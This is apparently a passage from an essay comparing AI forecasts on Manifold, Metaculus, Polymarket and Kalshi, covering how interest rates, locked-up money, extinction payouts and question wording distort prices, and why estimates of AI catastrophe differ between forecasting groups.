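The organisers ran a new survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, and Manifold copied its questions again. More people have traded on these. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* has 63 traders. The research organisation METR measures the length of software task that AI models can complete, and the market is about how many months that length takes to double. Traders give a 53% chance that it takes less than four months.

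Another 63 people have traded on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, which is about how Americans will answer a YouGov poll. In the last poll before the market opened, people who saw more drawbacks than benefits led by 11 points. Traders gave a 61% chance that the lead would be more than 10 points in the final poll of the year. Manifold's members are enthusiastic about AI, but they don't seem to expect the public to become more positive about it.

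The copies about harder tests have fewer traders. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* has 15, who think a score of 30% to 40% is most likely. Manifold's *What will be the best GSOBench score by Dec 31, 2026?*, about a test of making software run faster, has 12, who favour 70% to 80%.

None of these can settle before the end of the year. A comparison of Manifold with the survey after that should use Manifold's prices from 25 January, because later traders have had months to watch new models appear. Otherwise, Manifold would probably look more accurate just because its traders answered later.

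Early signs for 2026 suggest that people who expect rapid progress were again too cautious about software. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, reports that its author's mid-January forecast for METR's measure already looked clearly too low by early March. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that coding agents had improved faster than its writers expected over the previous three to five months. Both reports are weaker evidence than a settled survey would be, because these forecasters chose which forecasts to revisit publicly, and a surprise makes a better post than a forecast that came true.

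### The missing record for Polymarket and Kalshi

Nobody seems to have published a systematic record of settled AI contracts on Polymarket or Kalshi, even though these two sites handle most of the real money bet on AI and their old prices are available.

Most of that money is in bets that would reveal little about whether traders expect AI to move faster or slower than it does. A monthly contract on which company has the best model might list ten companies, of which one settles Yes and nine settle No. If traders overpriced Google, that error wouldn't show whether they overestimated the pace of AI in general. To measure that, a researcher would need contracts on when something will happen or how high a score will go.

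In late 2025 bettors gave GPT-6 a 49% chance of launching by the end of June 2026, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets: Google to win 2026 AI race*, but OpenAI began rolling it out on 3 September, AFP reported. LessWrong's readers had also expected GPT-5 too early. But a price of 49% is about equally far from either outcome, and two launches can't establish a pattern of early forecasts. Companies also choose their launch dates, so a late launch may reflect caution or marketing more than slow progress.

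Someone could build the record from public data by collecting every settled contract on an AI milestone and noting whether Yes meant fast or slow progress. They would then take each contract's price at a fixed point, such as a quarter of the way through its life, and add up the prices as the 2021 review added up probabilities. This would require many contracts. If prices are typically around 30 or 70 cents, luck alone moves the share that settle Yes by about 7 points either way in a sample of 41, the size of the 2021 review's. Detecting a skew of 5 points with reasonable confidence takes about 340 contracts, and more for AI milestones because their results depend on one another.

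## AI questions that will not be settled soon

The AI questions people argue about most, such as when AGI will arrive and whether AI will cause a catastrophe, haven't settled, so there is no track record to check. A crowd's prior beliefs can also last longest on these questions, because people who are wrong don't lose their bets until the questions settle.

In the earlier example, the market is split evenly between people who give every AI milestone a 70% chance and people who give it 30%. If they trade only on whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2035, the price starts at 50 cents and nobody gets paid for nine years. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the optimists hold 30% of the money under the logarithm rule, and the same traders would price AGI by 2045 at 42 cents, only 8 cents below the price nine years earlier.

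Traders can sell before a question settles, so some make or lose money earlier. But profiting from an early sale depends on guessing what other traders will think. A sceptic who buys No at 60 cents may be right about AGI and still lose a quarter of the money, if the price of No falls to 45 cents after the release of an impressive new model and the sceptic has to sell.

Results on nearer questions don't help much either, because people who are twenty years apart on AGI can forecast the same benchmark scores.

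Real-money exchanges also offer few long-term AI questions. In January 2026 Scott Alexander wondered in Astral Codex Ten whether Polymarket and Kalshi had the right questions. He suggested they cover questions such as whether scaling up current methods will lead to AGI and whether AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Some of his questions take too long to settle, some depend on other events, and some are hard to judge.

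### Money tied up for years

Tying up money for years keeps people away from distant questions, and it also pushes the price towards 50 cents.

Suppose a contract on an event two years away costs 10 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 12% could pay 10 cents for a Yes contract worth 12 cents to them, an expected gain of 20%. A trader who thinks the chance is 8% could pay 90 cents for a No contract worth 92 cents to them, an expected gain of 2.2%. A savings account at 4% a year would pay about 8% over the two years, so the first trader buys and the second leaves the money in the bank. With few people buying No, the price rises.

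The economist Caleb Maresca estimates the size of this effect in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, using an extension of Antweiler's 2012 model. In this model, an event with a true chance of 5% trades at about 11.5 cents when it is two years away. Even traders who know the true chance have little reason to correct that price, because a No contract bought at 88.5 cents is worth 95 cents on average, and that 7.3% gain over two years is less than a bank pays in interest. Likely events are underpriced by the same amount, so one with a 95% chance trades at about 88.5 cents.

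Prices can therefore make traders look more excited about AI than they are. If every trader gave AGI within two years a 5% chance, the price could be above 10%, and a critic might wrongly blame AI enthusiasts. On a distant event that traders think very likely, the price would make the same traders look too sceptical.

Maresca then ran an experiment with AI models as traders. Each of his 400 simulated markets had ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and each copy had $10,000 and instructions to be either fairly or very willing to take risks. He set the event's true probability at 5% or 95%, and privately told each copy how often the event had happened in 200 random trials at that probability. He also told the copies that the market would settle in either four days or two years, and that they could invest whatever they didn't bet.

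The final price was wrong by an average of 2.0 points when the event was four days away and 2.8 points when it was two years away. The difference, 0.72 points before rounding, is roughly a tenth of what the model predicted. When Maresca used the midpoint between bids and asking prices, as Polymarket does, the difference shrank to 0.4 points and could have been due to chance. The AI traders still favored the short markets, ending with 75% of their wealth in the four-day markets and 17% in the two-year ones.

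Maresca cites a 2013 study by Page and Clemen that found a larger effect. Across more than 500,000 trades on Intrade, it found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points at prices of 20 and 80 cents on contracts more than 100 days from settling. He suggests that much of this error reflects how hard distant events are to predict, a factor his experiment excluded by giving every trader equally good clues.

The experiment can show only a limited amount about AI, because its traders had 200 unbiased observations each and no strong opinions to start with. Nobody has even one such observation of whether AGI will arrive by 2035. The result is reassuring about tied-up money, but it doesn't show what happens when most of a crowd shares a mistaken prior.

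### What interest and loans change

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. In early 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% a year and Polymarket 4%, according to Maresca. In his experiment, interest cut the extra error on two-year markets from 0.72 points to 0.12 and raised the share of wealth held in those markets from 17% to 62%.

Interest makes it worthwhile to correct an overpriced contract. The buyer of No at 88.5 cents would collect about 8% in interest on top of the 7.3% gain, which is more than a bank deposit would pay. It is less than shares would earn if they return 10% a year, as Maresca assumes, so some people will still stay away. The exchanges pay interest on a contract's current price, not on what the buyer paid. A sceptic whose 1,000 No contracts fall from 60 cents to 45 earns interest on $450 instead of $600, so the reward for holding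 shrinks as the crowd moves further from the sceptic's view.

Although mana can't be deposited in a bank, traders who stake it on AGI by 2040 can't use it on next month's questions. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a market operator called money locked up for ten years a "classic problem" and mentioned loans as a possible solution. The site would lend traders back part of their stake. Someone who bet 1,000 mana on early AGI could borrow back 500 and bet it on another AI question. Loans would tie up less of a trader's mana in long questions, but they would also let one enthusiast move several prices with the same mana.

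Neither measure gives traders new information about AGI, so each helps only if it brings in people with better judgement than the existing traders.

### Contracts on human extinction

A trader who buys Yes on human extinction can never spend the winnings. Suppose a Yes contract on extinction within a year costs 10 cents, and a trader believes the chance is 30%. If people survive, the trader loses 10 cents, and if they don't, the trader isn't alive to collect. A No contract costs 90 cents and returns a dollar if people survive, a gain of 11%. The trader who expects disaster should therefore buy No, as should one who dismisses the risk, and their trades push the Yes price down whatever they believe.

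The price of Yes on a contract about human extinction within a year need not fall to zero. Once Yes costs 4 cents, No costs 96 cents and returns about 4% over the year, no more than a savings account, so traders have no reason to buy more. The market could then show a 4% chance of extinction that only reflects the interest rate. On a contract that runs to 2100, a dollar paid out at the end is worth about 5 cents today at 4% a year, so hardly anyone would lock up money to push the price down unless the exchange paid interest.

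Some people might still buy Yes to publicise the danger or to resell at a higher price after alarming news, but neither kind of purchase measures the probability of extinction.

Two people can avoid the problem if the sceptic pays first. For example, the sceptic could give the worrier $100 now, and the worrier would pay back $200 in ten years if humans still exist. At 4% a year, $100 grows to $148 in that time, so the worrier gains on average only if the chance of extinction within ten years is above 26%. But the sceptic has to trust the worrier to repay. An exchange could demand a deposit as security, but that would tie up the money the worrier wanted to spend in the meantime.

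Contracts on AGI can have the same problem. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* (2024) points out that markets can't reward a correct prediction if the predicted event prevents the payout, and many people think AGI might cause extinction. A trader might think there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 40% chance that, if it comes, it will kill everyone before the winners can spend their money. This trader would have a 30% chance of being able to spend the winnings from a Yes contract and a 50% chance for a No contract, so they should pay at most 30/80 of a dollar, or 37.5 cents, for Yes.

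A crowd that fears AI will kill everyone could therefore make early AGI look less likely than its members believe. The effect is probably small, because few of them expect everyone to die within weeks of an AGI announcement, but it is the opposite of the skew that critics expect.

### What an unpaid forecast can add

Metaculus members don't stake money, so interest rates don't distort their forecasts, but Metaculus can't score anyone after extinction either. A member once joked that the best strategy was to enter the lowest possible probability of extinction, since nobody would be left to care if it was wrong. In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one reader replied that this was hardly worth the trouble, because the member would benefit only if they lived until 2100, Metaculus still existed, and they still wanted the points. Another reader put the odds of all three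 at about one in 10,000.

This removes the reason to cheat, but also any reward for being accurate. The missing reward may explain why three Metaculus figures for this century, reported in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, are hard to reconcile. Members gave a 0.3% chance that humans will go extinct by 2100. A separate set of questions, on disasters that kill more than 95% of people, implied a 12.16% chance if every member counted equally and 3.66% when Metaculus gave more weight to members with better records.

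Wording explains part of the gap, since a disaster that kills 95% of people would leave 400 million alive. But in late October 2026, Metaculus members gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. That is more than three times the older figure for extinction from any cause by 2100, even though members expect AGI long before then.

These numbers are also easy to move. A forecaster called Linch, quoted in *Is it so much to ask*, thought one of their own comments had changed the crowd's estimate by about 10%. Forecasters disagree widely too. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, the middle half of forecasts ran from 14% to 52% on whether a catastrophe will kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period this century. In mid-2026, 468 forecasters gave a 25% chance that AI would be the cause of such a catastrophe if one happened (Metaculus' *Ragnarök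 Question Series*).

The best use of such forecasts may be to track how opinion changes. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the forecast chance that AI would cause near-extinction rose from 1.56% to 3.39%, while the figures for nuclear war and engineered diseases stayed at 0.06% and 0.07%. Forecasters apparently became more worried about AI in particular, but the questions also gained about 2,000 predictions around that time, so some of the rise may come from new arrivals who were already worried. The forecasts show what this crowd thinks, and members' records on short-term questions give some reason to take their views seriously, but their accuracy on questions like this is untested.

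### AGI dates on the four venues

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* gives the criteria for Metaculus's two main questions about AGI. A "weakly general" system has to do well on a language test and a school mathematics exam, explore all 24 rooms of an old Atari game, and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. A "general" system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on academic and programming questions.

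Manifold has a copy of the second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, and a more popular one of its own, *AGI When?*. Kalshi's contract and a Polymarket contract both depend on what one company, OpenAI, says. The Kalshi contract also appears in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, and the Polymarket contract appears in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*.

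| Venue | What has to happen | Date of the figure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The four "weakly general" tests | Late October 2026 | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus | The four "general" tests | Late October 2026 | Median November 2030 |
| Manifold | The same four "general" tests | December 2025 | Mean 2036 |
| Manifold | An AI can pass "a high quality, adversarial Turing test" | March 2026 | Mean 2036 |
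| Manifold | The same | May 2026 | Mean 2046 |
| Kalshi | OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI" | April 2026 | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Polymarket | OpenAI "announces that it has created an artificial general intelligence" | Early June 2026 | 12% before 2027 |

Question wording alone changes the forecasts in the table a lot, so the table doesn't reliably rank crowds by how excited they are about AI. The two Metaculus medians are 38 months apart. Metaculus members think weakly general AI will more likely than not arrive before 2028, but they give general AI slightly less than a 25% chance by then. Kalshi's 26% is far below the first probability and close to the second, so the difference between the two crowds could be large or very small depending on the question.

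Even the close match means little, because OpenAI could announce AGI for publicity when no system can build the model car, or avoid the word after a system has passed every test. Another company could also reach AGI first.

Kalshi and Polymarket list almost the same question, which makes their prices easier to compare. Kalshi's price was 15% in April and Polymarket's was 12% in June, but the shorter time left for an announcement could explain almost all of the difference. If 15% was right in the middle of April, with 260 days left, and the announcement was equally likely to come on any day, the chance for the 211 days left in early June would be about 12.4%. The prices match this closely even though Kalshi's customers are mostly American and Polymarket's mostly aren't. That doesn't prove that the two crowds think alike, since traders on one exchange can copy the other's price.

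Polymarket's 12% may still be higher than its traders' own estimates. If the true chance were 10%, a No contract bought at 88 cents would be worth 90, a gain of 2.3% in seven months. A savings account at 4% would pay about the same, so unless the position earned interest, traders would gain little by correcting the price. The market was also small, which limited what anyone could win. According to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*, 504 people had traded about $78,000 in total, and the market had about $9,000 of liquidity. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in a single week.

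Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question on general AI uses the same criteria, but its forecast date is more than five years later. Much of this gap arises because Metaculus shows the median while Manifold shows the mean, which a few very late dates raise much more. The Metaculus forecast puts a 25% probability on dates after October 2036. If those dates average 2050 (a guess), the mean of the whole Metaculus forecast is about 2035.

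Tied-up mana could explain another year or two of the gap. Manifold users bet on separate years, most of which are unlikely, and unlikely outcomes on distant questions tend to be overpriced. If each of the 20 years from 2030 to 2049 is priced one percentage point too high, a mean that would otherwise be 2031 rises by nearly two years. The copy also had only 23 traders, and its figure is ten months older than the Metaculus one. With so many other possible explanations, the gap is not evidence that Manifold's members are more sceptical about AGI than Metaculus's.

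Forecasts on these questions move so much that two venues recorded a few months apart could differ by about two years even if their members agreed. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025, October 2032 in late July 2026, and November 2030 three months later.

Manifold's own question is harder to interpret. Its mean jumped from 2036 to 2046 in about two months. The last possible answer is 2049 or later, and if the remaining probability were all on 2035, that answer would need nearly 80% to produce a mean of 2046. Manifold's users probably did not become that pessimistic about AI so quickly. A few large bets could have moved the price, or traders may have decided that nobody will ever hold the test. One commenter argued that no company would train an AI to lie as well as the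 test requires. Another cited an experiment in which people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted only five minutes.

In October 2025, the median forecast among 175 Metaculus members was that an AI would first pass a similar test in May 2029 (Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022)).

Looser wording adds another source of disagreement, because traders have to predict how a question will be judged as well as how the technology will develop. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* was about whether a system that can do any intellectual task a human can would exist and be public by then, but it had no test for deciding this. Its creator later deleted their account, and traders argued about how to settle it and the matching questions for later years.

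Forecasts on the same site can conflict too. In late October 2026, Metaculus members expected weakly general AI in September 2027 and superintelligence 28 months after it, which implies January 2030. Yet they expected the first general AI ten months later, in November 2030. Only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, so the two groups may hold different views.

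But a single group with consistent beliefs can produce the same kind of conflict. Suppose three people expect weak AGI in one, two and nine years respectively, and general AI in two, ten and ten years. The median forecasts, two and ten years, are eight years apart, yet two of the three people expect a gap of only one year.

### The 25% and the 2%

In September 2022 a group of forecasters with strong records estimated a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2022). Metaculus's figure for an AI catastrophe was then 2 to 2.5%, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked how one estimate could be ten times the other. The two groups of forecasters differed, and they were also answering different questions.

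Samotsvety estimated the chance of "misaligned AI takeover by 2100", assuming no other catastrophe happens before there is AI advanced enough to plan and act strategically. The Metaculus figure was the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of people within five years and at least 95% within 25 years. An AI that seized control of the world but left everyone alive would count toward Samotsvety's estimate but not the Metaculus figure.

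The crowd's outlook did matter within Samotsvety. Eleven members estimated the danger from AI, with answers from 3% to 91.5%. Among the five who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before joining, the combined estimate was 14%. These five disagreed with the group mainly about the danger, not about whether the technology would arrive. They gave transformative AI by 2100 an 86% chance, compared with 81% for the whole group. But Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging, so the 14% comes from only three people.

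Three rough adjustments explain part of the gap. Starting from the less committed members lowers the estimate from 25% to 14%. If there is a 10% chance that another catastrophe comes first, removing Samotsvety's condition lowers it to 12.6%. If half of all AI takeovers would leave more than 5% of people alive, it drops further, to 6.3%. The 10% and the half are invented, though not extreme, and with them the two forecasts still differ by a factor of about three.

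The way Metaculus combined its forecasts might explain the rest. Its published AI figures gave more weight to members with better records, and in the later comparison that weighting lowered the figure from 12.16% to 3.66%, also a factor of about three. It is unclear whether the weighting made as large a difference in 2022.

Samotsvety's members had also read more about the question. Most had at least looked through a long report on the danger by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and the member who compiled the forecasts guessed that fewer than a fifth of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done comparable work. Samotsvety's estimate could be better informed as a result, but it could also be higher because people who choose to spend weeks on a report about AI risk are likely to be worried already.

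Different groups can still disagree widely when the wording is the same. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 forecasters. The superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 2.13% chance and the domain experts gave it 12%, even though they had months to persuade each other. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports a wider gap. The worried group gave an existential catastrophe from AI a 20% chance and the sceptics gave it 0.12%, but the organisers had chosen the 22 participants because they disagreed.

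So priors can account for a sixfold gap or more on catastrophe, where forecasters share little evidence. The institute also gave a Metaculus figure for comparison, 3.99%, which is much closer to the superforecasters' figure than to the experts', despite the site's ties to people worried about AI.
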